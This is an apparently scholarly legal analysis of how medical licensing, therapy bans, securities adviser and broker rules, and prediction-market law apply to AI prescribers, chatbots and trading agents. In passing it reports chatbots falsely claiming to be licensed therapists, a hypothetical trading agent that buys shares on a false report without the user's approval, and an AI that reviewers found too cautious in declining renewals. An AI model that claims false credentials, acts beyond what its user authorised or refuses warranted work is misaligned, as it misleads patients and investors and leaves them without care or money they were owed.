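In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company and one product. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. Outside clinicians review each proposal, and officials try to break a test version supplied by the applicant, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

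Doctronic, a health chatbot company, was the first to use this route for prescriptions. Its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The waiver is in a schedule to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The licensing division promises not to enforce the rules on unlawful conduct, but only when the AI authorizes a renewal as the agreement describes. It makes a similar promise about the state's telehealth law, and it promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient.

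The waiver is enforcement discretion written as a contract. The AI's work still meets the definition of medical practice, and the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The waiver limits enforcement only by the licensing division. An injured patient can still sue, other state bodies can still act, and federal law is unaffected.

Every renewal is issued under the name of a licensed physician, which is presumably how the pilot meets the federal rule on who may prescribe. The office calls this physician the accountable practitioner and says the licensing standards for such doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the schedule, in which the division waives disciplinary action against the same doctor for the same act. The doctor and the company can still be held liable in court. Patients keep their malpractice claims, and companies must insure against AI-related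 harm or set aside their own funds to cover it.

To renew a prescription, a patient first proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, an American network of prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and applies clinical guidelines. If the guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as AI-generated. It passes unusual cases to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

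Doctors check less as the pilot advances. Under the signed agreement, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, check every renewal after the fact for the next 1,000, and then review 5 to 10 per cent each month. The office later tightened the first step, so each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

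Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Where the reviewer wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, reviewers thought it too cautious 31 per cent of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so these figures justify more supervised testing but not yet unsupervised use. The state has started an independent review.

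In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying the board had learned of it only once the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also complained that the letter should have come out of a public meeting, and reminded the members that the board's role is advisory. The board therefore had no veto over the software, even though it licenses the doctors whose work the software partly does. The office and the board have since formed a working group.

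### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

A renewal starts from a human doctor's decision, but in some services an AI makes the initial decision too. Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot of such a service in Utah on 5 October 2026. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a service for mild to moderate acne. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can prescribe only medicines applied to the skin, from a list the state approved in advance. A human clinician handles severe cases and all other medicines.

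ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the stages as the company describes them:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

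Nolla may advance only with 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampling cannot begin before 28 December 2026. Even if 100 patients come through without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Serious harm from acne creams is rare, so the early stages will mostly measure whether the AI agrees with doctors. They will provide much less evidence about rare errors, such as mistaking another skin disease for acne.

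The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service and from selling users' data, and requires it to obtain any federal permission itself. The state accepts FDA clearance as one kind of evidence that a product works, alongside academic studies and the company's own tests, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. An app that reads photographs of skin could therefore satisfy Utah and still be an unauthorized device under FDA rules.

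Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said of the earlier renewal pilot that the state was in effect giving "something that is not human a medical license" (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The office denies that its agreements license anyone. It is right about the law, since a waiver covers one task and the state can withdraw it without the hearing a doctor would normally get. But a Nolla patient receives a diagnosis and a prescription, which until now only a licensed person could lawfully provide.

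### State bans on AI therapy

Other legislatures have moved in the opposite direction, mainly on psychotherapy. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.

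Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary tasks, such as keeping notes, if they take full responsibility for the results. They need the client's written consent before using it with a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans without their review. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

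Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, bars AI companies from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, or that a character in them is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor. Companies also may not offer Nevadans a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Clinicians may use AI for administrative work but must check its output, and public schools may not use it to replace counsellors in mental health matters.

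Neither law clearly covers a general chatbot that consoles a grieving user. In Nevada the company is probably safe if it makes no professional claims, because it did not program the system specifically for therapy. The outcome in Illinois is less certain. Consolation might "improve" someone's mental health, so read literally, the definition could cover any sympathetic conversation. But the act's list of therapeutic communications, which includes emotional support, applies to conversations in a clinical or professional setting, and the exemptions show that lawmakers did not want to require a license for every form of comfort. The better reading is that Illinois prohibits offering therapy, and that a company becomes liable when it promotes or designs its chatbot for that purpose. The ban clearly covers therapy apps, and at least one withdrew from the state.

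Utah regulates these apps instead of banning them. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits what companies may do with users' personal information and requires them to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. In December 2024, the state had already given regulatory relief to ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for young people that its makers meant to complement human therapists (TechBuzz, 2024). A company could offer the same counselling app lawfully in Utah and face fines for it in Illinois. FDA authorization might not protect the company in Illinois, because the state's act has no exception for authorized devices.

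### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

Licensing laws usually restrict who may use a professional title as well as who may do the work, and the title rules have become a pressing issue for chatbots that play characters. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group, complained to the FTC and to attorneys general and licensing boards across the country that chatbots on two platforms claimed to be licensed therapists. The platforms were Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, and Meta's AI Studio. The coalition accused the companies of enabling unlicensed practice.

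In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation of both platforms, saying that such chatbots impersonated licensed professionals and invented qualifications. He relied on the state's law against deceptive trade practices, not on its licensing law. This route is easier for an enforcer because the state can show that a chatbot's claim to hold a licence is false without proving that a machine can practise a profession or that the conversation amounted to treatment. But a company can comply by removing the claim while its chatbot keeps giving the same advice.

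California has extended title protection to cover AI companies. Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars them from using words or design features that falsely suggest their systems' advice comes from a licensed health professional, and the professional boards can enforce the rule. Some companion chatbot statutes contain similar bans.

### Should the FDA judge professional competence?

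The competency-based approach in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would bring device law closer to licensing. It suits chatbots because they, like doctors, may face almost any question. Medical schools and hospitals deal with that by testing a sample of what trainees know and then gradually reducing supervision. Utah's phases follow the same pattern, and the experts Sunil cites want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors.

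Critics object that this is the states' job. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion among regulators. Supreme Court precedent gives the objection some support. *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) upheld a state's power to license doctors. *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006) stopped the US attorney general from using federal drug law to declare that assisted suicide, which Oregon allowed, was not legitimate medicine, because Congress had left general regulation of the profession to the states. A critic can argue that an agency that certifies clinical competence is in effect licensing practitioners, and after *Loper Bright* courts do not have to defer to the FDA's view of its own powers.

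That history does not rule out FDA authority to run the tests. An examination modelled on a doctor's licensing exam is one way to gather the evidence of safety and effectiveness that device law requires. The statutory bar on interfering with medical practice protects a human practitioner's choices about devices, and here the AI is the device. Central testing would also spare fifty state boards from each having to examine a model that its maker may update every few months.

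The objection is stronger if a company claims that FDA authorization overrides state licensing law, because federal device law displaces some state requirements. An FDA regulation preserves state licensing of the healing arts and of related occupations "that administer, dispense, or sell devices". Its drafters had human professionals in mind, though, and a court might not extend it to a device that practises medicine itself. Illinois could face this argument if the FDA ever authorizes a therapy chatbot. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would avoid the conflict by letting an AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law only if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

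### Four cases at the boundary

A self-help book on depression is not therapy under any of these laws, because its author gives every reader the same words and evaluates nobody. New York's highest court took a similar view of legal advice in 1967, when it allowed the sale of a book on avoiding probate despite the objection that its author was practising law without a licence. Illinois and Nevada exempt self-help materials that do not purport to offer professional care.

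A symptom checker is a closer case because it responds to one person's answers. If it lists possible causes and advises when to see a doctor, the result is hard to call a diagnosis, and the FDA has long said that it does not intend to enforce device rules against simple checkers like this. If it reads the user's records and names a single condition, it comes much closer to meeting both definitions. A state board could then argue that the company is diagnosing "by any means", although boards have traditionally pursued people.

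A chatbot persona called "therapist" may break the law before it gives any advice. Nevada prohibits the label itself, and a false claim to hold a licence can lead to a deception case anywhere. Companies can reply that users know the character is fictional, as they do when an actor plays a surgeon. That defence is weaker when a distressed user asks whether the therapist is real and the chatbot supplies a licence number. It is also harder to decide who made the claim when another user wrote the character. On platforms with user-written characters, a duty to remove such claims may therefore matter more than Nevada's rule against programming a system to make them.

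An AI that prescribes is the clearest case of professional practice, because the definition of practice includes prescribing. A company can lawfully offer one only if a licensed prescriber makes the decision or the state waives its rule, as Utah has. A doctor who approves every prescription after real review is practising medicine and using the AI as a tool. If the doctor reviews only one case in ten, and only afterwards, the other nine prescriptions carry the doctor's name even though the doctor took no part in the decision.

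## Investment adviser and broker: AI that gives advice or places trades

American securities law, like licensing law, regulates people by the work they do. An investment adviser tells clients what to buy or sell, and a broker carries out their trades. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees both, although the states supervise most small advisers. An adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty throughout the relationship. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a trade, but a broker owes much less to a customer who chooses trades alone. AI makes the two categories harder to apply, because one program can choose a share and order it, and the company that made the program may not be registered as either.

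### The definition of investment adviser

The U.S. Code defines an investment adviser as "any person who, for compensation, engages in the business of advising others", directly or "through publications or writings", about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who issues reports on securities for pay as part of a regular business.

A "person" here is a human or a company. An AI model is neither, so any duty to register falls on the human or company behind it.

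Since 1987, the SEC's staff has read "compensation" to include any economic benefit, such as a commission on the trades that follow the advice. A free app can therefore meet this element if its owner earns money when users trade.

Whether someone "engages in the business" is less definite. In the treatise chapter *Investment Adviser Status Questions*, Kirsch and Hanna (2012) say it depends on whether the person holds themselves out as an adviser, whether they receive special pay for the advice, and how specific and regular the advice is. The advice must also concern securities, which include shares, bonds and options on them, but not gold bars or houses.

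Congress also wrote several exclusions. One covers lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their profession. A similar one covers brokers who receive no special compensation for the advice. The publisher's exclusion covers companies and people who publish newspapers, news magazines or financial periodicals, as long as the publication is "bona fide" and its circulation is "general and regular".

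The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) is the leading case on the publisher's exclusion. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences including misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters with market commentary and share recommendations, and the SEC sued to stop him. Justice Stevens, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, accepted that Lowe met the basic definition of an investment adviser because he sold analyses of securities as a regular business, but held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion.

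Stevens read "bona fide" as genuine, meaning that a publication offers disinterested commentary and does not promote shares for the publisher's own gain. The words describe the publication, so Lowe's criminal record did not matter. The requirement of "general and regular" circulation excluded tipsters who send bulletins in response to market events. Lowe's letters had come out irregularly, but nothing suggested that he timed them to market activity.

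According to Stevens, Congress wanted in 1940 to regulate personalized advice "attuned to a client's concerns" without licensing the press. In a footnote, he noted that the SEC had not shown that Lowe had authority over subscribers' funds, that subscribers had delegated decisions about their accounts to him, or that he had individual exchanges with them about investments. This footnote may now be the most useful part of the opinion, because an AI service can have all three features.

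Justice White, joined by two others, agreed only with the result. He thought Lowe was an adviser, because Congress had expressly covered people who advise through publications and the majority's reading gave those words almost no effect. In his view, the First Amendment prevented the SEC from imposing a complete ban on the newsletters. He also noted that the SEC could not tell whether a publisher was disinterested without seeing the publisher's shareholdings, and that it had no power to demand them from anyone it did not already know to be an adviser. The SEC would have the same problem with an AI company that had undisclosed deals with brokers or fund managers.

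A later comment on state securities legislation, published by the Maine Legislature, extends the exclusion to electronic media only if they meet both conditions in *Lowe*. The comment cites *SEC v. Park* (2000), in which a federal court refused to dismiss the SEC's complaint against an investment website.

### Four services tested against the definition

Lowe involved a printed newsletter that gave every subscriber the same share tips, so the publisher of such a newsletter need not register as an investment adviser. The publisher would lose that protection by taking money to promote a share, and probably by adding personal consultations.

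A robo-adviser is software that asks about a client's age, income and risk tolerance, then builds a portfolio and often manages it, usually for a percentage of the assets. The company that runs it is clearly an adviser, because it charges a fee, advertises investment advice, fits the advice to the client and may have authority to trade. SEC staff guidance in 2017 treated these companies as ordinary registered advisers, so the law has long accepted that regulated advice can come from software.

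A general chatbot is much harder to classify. Suppose a subscriber asks one whether to sell shares in a named carmaker. The developer receives a subscription fee, and the answer concerns a security. To avoid being classed as an adviser, the developer would argue that it is not in the business of advising, because it does not present itself as an adviser, charges nothing extra for financial answers and sells a product that people mostly use for other things. But the SEC staff's 1987 interpretation also covers anyone who gives specific investment advice on more than rare occasions, as a popular chatbot with no restrictions would.

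The publisher's exclusion does not fit this service well either, because a chatbot composes each answer for one reader and the answer has no circulation. The U.S. Supreme Court protected communications that "remain entirely impersonal". If the user reveals nothing personal, the answer may still be as impersonal as a newspaper column, and the Court's reasons for protecting the press apply fairly well. They apply less well if the user adds that he is 62 and has half his savings in the carmaker, and the chatbot takes this into account. On this reading, the developer's status depends partly on what users type, which is awkward because the law requires advisers to register before they start.

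A company cannot credibly claim that its chatbot gives only impersonal advice if the chatbot has access to the user's portfolio. If the company offers the chatbot for investing and earns money from it, the company is very likely an investment adviser. Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, accepted that this applied to its own product and registered as an adviser.

### Coinbase registers an AI adviser

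Coinbase Advisor is a chatbot that recommends portfolios of crypto assets, shares and derivatives. Coinbase promises on its product page that "every recommendation is personalized, and every action requires your approval". The registered adviser is a subsidiary, Coinbase Advisors, LLC. The technology news site DIGIT explains that the legal status belongs to that company, not to the AI model.

*Coinbase Advisors*, a profile by the data firm FINTRX, dates the subsidiary's registration to 27 May 2026. Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the short summary that the SEC requires advisers to give retail clients, is dated 24 April but already describes the firm as registered. The company presumably wrote it in advance for the clients it expected to take on. The company says it gives advice only through the internet. It probably relied on an SEC rule that lets internet-only advisers register federally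 without managing the large sums the agency usually requires.

Under its terms, the service acts as an adviser rather than a broker. Coinbase Advisors gives "non-discretionary" advice, so the client must decide on and make every trade. The firm does not monitor clients' accounts, but it periodically reviews the language model's outputs. It charges no advisory fee, but it may share in the revenue of affiliated Coinbase companies that carry out the trades or hold the assets. It acknowledges that this gives it a reason to steer clients towards those companies, and accepts that it must act in the client's best interest.

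Coinbase's product page warns that outputs "may be inaccurate or incomplete and should not be your only source". The maker of an unregistered chatbot might use a similar warning to argue that its product is not an adviser. The warning helps Coinbase much less, because the Investment Advisers Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act. Registration also exposes Coinbase to inspection, and Armstrong Teasdale's *Key SEC Updates* reports that SEC examiners have made AI used to advise retail investors one of their priorities. Because those examinations cover registered firms, a company that accepts that it is an adviser will probably face closer scrutiny than a rival that disputes it.

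### The personal recommendation in EU and UK law

EU law has a more exact test. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, defines investment advice as giving a client a personal recommendation about transactions in financial instruments. Under a supplementary regulation, a recommendation is personal only if the firm addresses it to someone as an investor or an investor's agent, and either presents it as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances. It must also recommend a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not qualify, although the drafters made clear that a firm can give a personal recommendation over the internet.

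Under this test, a newsletter does not give advice, but a robo-adviser that picks named funds for each client does. A chatbot that answers "should I sell?" from general facts about the carmaker probably makes no personal recommendation, but one that weighs the user's age and savings does. So does one that tells the user that selling "is right for you", even if the answer used no information about the user, because presenting a step as suitable is enough. A suggestion to hold more bonds and fewer shares is not covered, because it names no particular product. In the United States, however, the SEC's staff has treated such suggestions as advice about securities.

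EU law places trading agents in a different category from chatbots. A firm that manages a client's investments at its own discretion provides portfolio management, which needs its own authorization. In 2012 the European Securities and Markets Authority took the view that a firm also does this when it automatically carries out trading signals in a client's account without the client approving each trade. An AI agent that chooses and orders shares without its user's approval looks very similar.

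The United Kingdom kept the personal recommendation test after leaving the EU, but it mainly benefits firms authorized by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Since 2018, most of these firms have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. Unauthorized businesses face an older and wider test, which covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice ignores the customer's circumstances. An unauthorized chatbot developer is therefore more likely to be giving regulated advice than an authorized bank whose chatbot writes the same words.

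The British exclusion for publications covers only those whose main purpose is something other than giving investment advice or leading people to trade. The SEC argued for a similar reading of the American exclusion in *Lowe* and lost. A tip sheet from an unauthorized publisher may therefore be illegal in London and lawful in New York. A general chatbot has a better claim to the British exclusion than the tip sheet, since most people use it for other purposes, but a court would first have to accept that it is a news or information service.

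In 2025 the FCA said it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. It already accepts in its guidance that a firm can give advice through interactive software. In January 2026 the agency asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official, to review how AI could change retail financial services. Since April 2026 it has also offered permission for "targeted support", in which an authorized firm suggests products to groups of consumers with similar characteristics without giving each of them full personal advice. A chatbot could deliver this service, but only for a firm with that permission. People who lose money on advice from an unauthorized chatbot generally cannot use the Financial Ombudsman Service or the industry's compensation scheme.

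### The definition of broker

American law defines a broker as a person in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Congress defined neither "effecting" nor being "engaged in the business", as National Law Review's *Order Management System's SEC Settlement Leaves More Questions Than Answers* points out. Courts instead weigh whether a person handles customers' orders or money, solicits investors, recommends or negotiates trades, and receives pay that depends on trades taking place. A person can be a broker without doing all of these.

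Transaction-based pay has caused the most argument. According to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026), the SEC long treated it as a "hallmark" of a broker. In 2021 the agency settled a case against Neovest, whose software helped investment firms manage their orders, for acting as an unregistered broker. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that the SEC risked drawing "an arbitrary line between firms based simply on their compensation model". Her objection has some force, because two programs that send the same order to the same place expose the customer to much the same risk of error. However, the one paid per trade gives its owner a reason to encourage trading.

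In *SEC v. Coinbase* (2024), a federal court in New York rejected the part of the SEC's case that claimed Coinbase acted as a broker by offering a digital wallet that charged 1 per cent on trades. The commission alone did not make Coinbase a broker. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026), the court ruled this way because Coinbase did not perform "key trading functions" or make investment recommendations through the wallet.

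### The SEC staff's line between a tool and a broker

The SEC's staff moved towards the court's position on 13 April 2026. Its *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of Certain User Interfaces* (2026) concerns websites, browser extensions and apps that help people trade crypto assets that are legally securities, including tokenized versions of ordinary shares. The user holds the assets in a wallet that only the user controls, and chooses what to buy or sell, how much, and at what price. The software turns these choices into commands that a blockchain can read, and the user signs and sends them. The staff will not object if the software's provider does not register as a broker, as long as it meets a long list of conditions.

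Most of the conditions keep decisions with the user. The provider may invite people to use its software, but not to make a particular trade. Users must be able to change the default settings. If the software shows several routes for a trade, users must be able to sort them by objective factors such as price or speed, and the provider may not call one route the "best price" or the "most reliable". The provider may not exercise discretion over trades beyond what the staff describes. The software must follow objective parameters that the provider discloses beforehand and that outsiders can verify.

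The provider may charge a fixed fee for each trade, which can be a percentage. WilmerHale calls this a notable departure from the staff's earlier position. Only the user may pay the fee, and it must be the same regardless of the product, route or trading partner. This rules out payment for order flow, in which trading firms pay an intermediary to send them customers' orders.

The statement does not protect a provider that gives investment advice, holds customers' assets, executes trades, or takes or routes orders. The distinction between routing an order and preparing one for the user to send is subtle, and WilmerHale notes that the staff seems to rely on it. In the staff's view, a tool converts an instruction that the user has already decided on. A company comes closer to being a broker when it influences the decision, receives the order or handles the money.

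An AI agent that decides what to buy fails these conditions. Even a language model that only translates "buy ten shares if the price drops below $50" into code might fail, because nobody can easily verify in advance how a large model will handle every instruction. A provider that fails the conditions is not automatically a broker, because the SEC or a court would still have to apply the statutory definition.

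The protection is also weak because the staff's statement has no legal force, binds neither the commissioners nor a private plaintiff, and lapses after five years unless the commissioners act sooner. Peirce (2026), in *Interfacing With Our Inner Demons*, welcomed it but wants a more permanent approach that revisits the definition of broker. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, asked for a formal rule with public comment. Katten's *SEC Outlines Time-Limited Path Forward for Crypto User Interface Providers* reports that in March the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, had granted a similar concession to a wallet company. Neither agency was dealing with AI agents that place orders for ordinary shares in a brokerage account.

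### How agentic trading works

In agentic trading, an AI agent chooses or places orders in a customer's account. FINRA is the industry body that supervises American brokers under the SEC. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for member firms, describes "trade execution agents" that analyse markets, devise strategies and execute trades with varying amounts of human oversight. The newer services let customers use an outside agent.

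Robinhood, an American brokerage app, introduced a service of this kind called Agentic Trading. Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, dates its launch to less than a month before 23 June 2026. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes an agent that scans a news alert, spots an opportunity and places a trade before the customer has finished a morning coffee. A typical trade on such a service goes through these steps:

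1. The customer picks an AI agent made by another company and gives it access to a brokerage account.
2. The customer gives it a goal or a rule in ordinary language.
3. The agent gathers information, often using a model that a third company developed, and settles on an order.
4. The agent sends the order to the brokerage platform, with or without asking the customer first.
5. The platform executes the order in the customer's account.

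The platform's terms distance it from every step before the last. In a letter to the SEC published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), members of Congress summarized the disclosures for these services. The platforms may not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate, complete or suitable, and they do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. They also warn that agents may misinterpret instructions, rely on outdated information and behave unexpectedly.

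Before customers could bring their own AI, the company that supplied a retail investor's AI often also owed the investor duties. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) stresses that the SEC and FINRA hold registered firms to the same obligations when they use generative AI to produce recommendations. That principle settles the broker's obligations if its own AI recommends a bad trade, but it helps much less if the customer brings the AI and the broker says it made no recommendation.

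### Who answers for a losing trade

Suppose a customer named Dana has $20,000 in a brokerage account. She pays $20 a month for a trading agent, connects it to the account and tells it to grow her savings without taking big risks. The agent, which runs on a model licensed from another company, reads a false report that a small drug company has won approval for a medicine, and buys 300 shares at $40 each without asking her. The next day the drug company denies the report and Dana sells the shares at $26 each, losing $4,200, about a fifth of her savings.

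Dana is neither the adviser nor the broker, because both definitions concern services to others and she was trading for herself. The platform will treat the order as hers because she gave the agent access. She would become an adviser only if she ran the agent for other people for pay. If she had built the agent herself from free software, nobody in the transaction might be in the business of advising her.

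The platform is the broker. It is registered, and it held her money, received the order and executed it. It must therefore seek the best reasonably available terms for the trade and keep records of it. If it sends orders directly to an exchange, SEC rules also require controls to block orders that exceed set limits or look like errors, but an order for 300 shares at the market price would not look like an error.

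Dana's best argument against the platform is Regulation Best Interest, since putting more than half of a cautious person's savings into one small drug company is hard to defend. The rule applies only if the platform recommended the trade or an investment strategy. The Securities Exchange Act voids contract terms that waive compliance, so a disclaimer cannot remove a duty the platform has. The platform can, however, use the disclaimer as evidence that it recommended nothing and the duty never arose. That evidence would be weaker if the platform ranked the available agents, promoted this one or took payment from its maker.

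The agent's maker is the strongest candidate for adviser. It had all three features that the SEC failed to show in *Lowe*: access to the customer's account, delegated authority to decide, and individual exchanges about investments. It also took a fee and sold the agent for trading. A federal appeals court in New York held in *Abrahamson v. Fleschner* (1977) that people who manage others' money can be advisers, so the maker could be one even if the agent bought shares without advising Dana of anything. In a closer case, *SEC v. Terry's Tips* (2006), a federal court in Vermont allowed the SEC to pursue a newsletter publisher as an unregistered adviser. The publisher had arranged for subscribers' brokers to carry out its recommended trades automatically.

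The maker would reply that it sold a tool and that Dana gave the instruction. This would be a good defence if she had written a precise rule, such as buying ten shares of a named company whenever the price fell below $50. But she gave only a goal, and the agent chose the security, the amount and when to trade. The defence is also better for the maker of a general assistant that Dana connected on her own initiative, because that company could deny being in the business of investment advice.

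The maker is less likely to be a broker. Investment advisers routinely send orders to brokers without becoming brokers. A maker paid for each trade, or by the platform for bringing it orders, would be at much greater risk of being classed as one. The April statement would not protect that maker, because Dana traded ordinary shares through a brokerage account.

The model's developer has the weakest connection to the trade. It sold another company access to a general model, had no dealings with Dana and probably never knew about the order. But if Dana had connected the developer's own assistant, the developer would also be the agent's maker, and the arguments above would apply to it.

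Even if Dana wins the argument about who advised her, she may not recover her money. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a client can sue under the Investment Advisers Act only to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what she paid for the advice, less the value of any benefit she received. Dana might get back some of her $20 a month but not the $4,200. To recover more, she would need a claim under state law, such as one that the agent was a defective product, or a claim against the platform. She would also have to prove what went wrong. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, the risks FINRA has identified include agents whose decisions over several steps are hard to trace and agents that act beyond the user's intended authority.

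Classifying the maker as an adviser would therefore help mostly before a loss occurs. A registered adviser must understand a client's goals well enough to give suitable advice, disclose its conflicts of interest, keep records and let examiners inspect them. Those duties would give the maker a reason to stop its agent from putting $12,000 into one company's stock based on one report.

### The SEC's unanswered questions

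On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions. Among other things, they asked whether the agency approved the launch of agentic trading, whether a customer's use of an outside agent limits or removes any of a broker's obligations, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser. The members also worry that agents trained on similar data could all trade in the same direction and make markets more volatile. They expect agents to move into options, crypto assets, futures and event contracts, whose own legal category is in dispute.

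The members asked for written answers by 31 July. By mid-August the SEC had published none.

Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers and funds, had already raised some of the same questions. Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* (2025) reports that he asked in a speech on 2 December 2025 whether an AI agent's output is marketing or investment advice, when an AI system might itself have to register, and who is liable if its advice is wrong. He returned to the subject on 3 February 2026 in a talk to the fund industry. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) adds the question of how anyone would supervise such a system. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Division Director Proposes AI-Powered Disclosure, Invites Industry Collaboration*, Daly called these problems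 "solvable" and invited companies to work on them with the agency rather than wait for rules.

Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026) shows that Daly's February remarks were about how funds deliver information to investors. He had in mind AI agents that answer questions about a fund's fees and risks, not agents that trade. The law is less uncertain there because a registered fund or adviser would normally offer the agent and could be held responsible for it. His question about registering the AI system itself also has a fairly clear answer, since the current statute covers only people and companies. Which company must register is a harder question, and the House members asked it directly.

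The letter also urges the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal. The proposal, made when Gary Gensler led the agency, would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. A revived version could stop a brokerage app from using its own AI to push customers towards trades that profit the app. It would do little about outside agents, because the proposal covered only brokers and advisers, and an agent's maker could still claim to be neither.

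## Bet, derivative or security: the prediction market cases

The House members who wrote to the SEC in June 2026 expected AI trading agents to move into event contracts, which pay out according to whether a stated event happens and are traded on exchanges called prediction markets. Kalshi, one such exchange, says its contracts on sports results are derivatives, which would put them under the CFTC. Dozens of states say they are illegal bets. Regional federal appeals courts have given opposite answers, the Third Circuit in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026) and the Ninth Circuit in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). AI has had little to do with the dispute so far, but the result will determine which rules govern an agent that trades these contracts.

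### The three definitions

A bet traditionally has three elements: a stake of some value, a result that depends on chance, and a prize for the winner. States differ over how much skill a game can involve before it stops being gambling. Many avoid that question for sports by naming sports bets in their statutes.

A swap was originally an exchange of payments, such as fixed interest for variable interest. Congress defined the term much more broadly in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. One part of the definition, now in the Commodity Exchange Act, covers any contract under which a payment depends on whether, or to what extent, an event occurs. The event must be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Neither party has to be hedging a risk.

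Securities include shares, bonds and "investment contracts", which the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). A Florida company sold strips of an orange grove, usually with a contract under which its affiliate tended the trees and sold the fruit. Most buyers lived elsewhere and knew nothing about oranges. The Court held that these sales were securities because each buyer put money into a common enterprise and expected profits solely from the efforts of others. Later courts have relaxed "solely" and ask whether the significant efforts are other people's. The *Howey* test depends on economic substance, so a product can be a security even if the seller calls it land, a club membership or a game.

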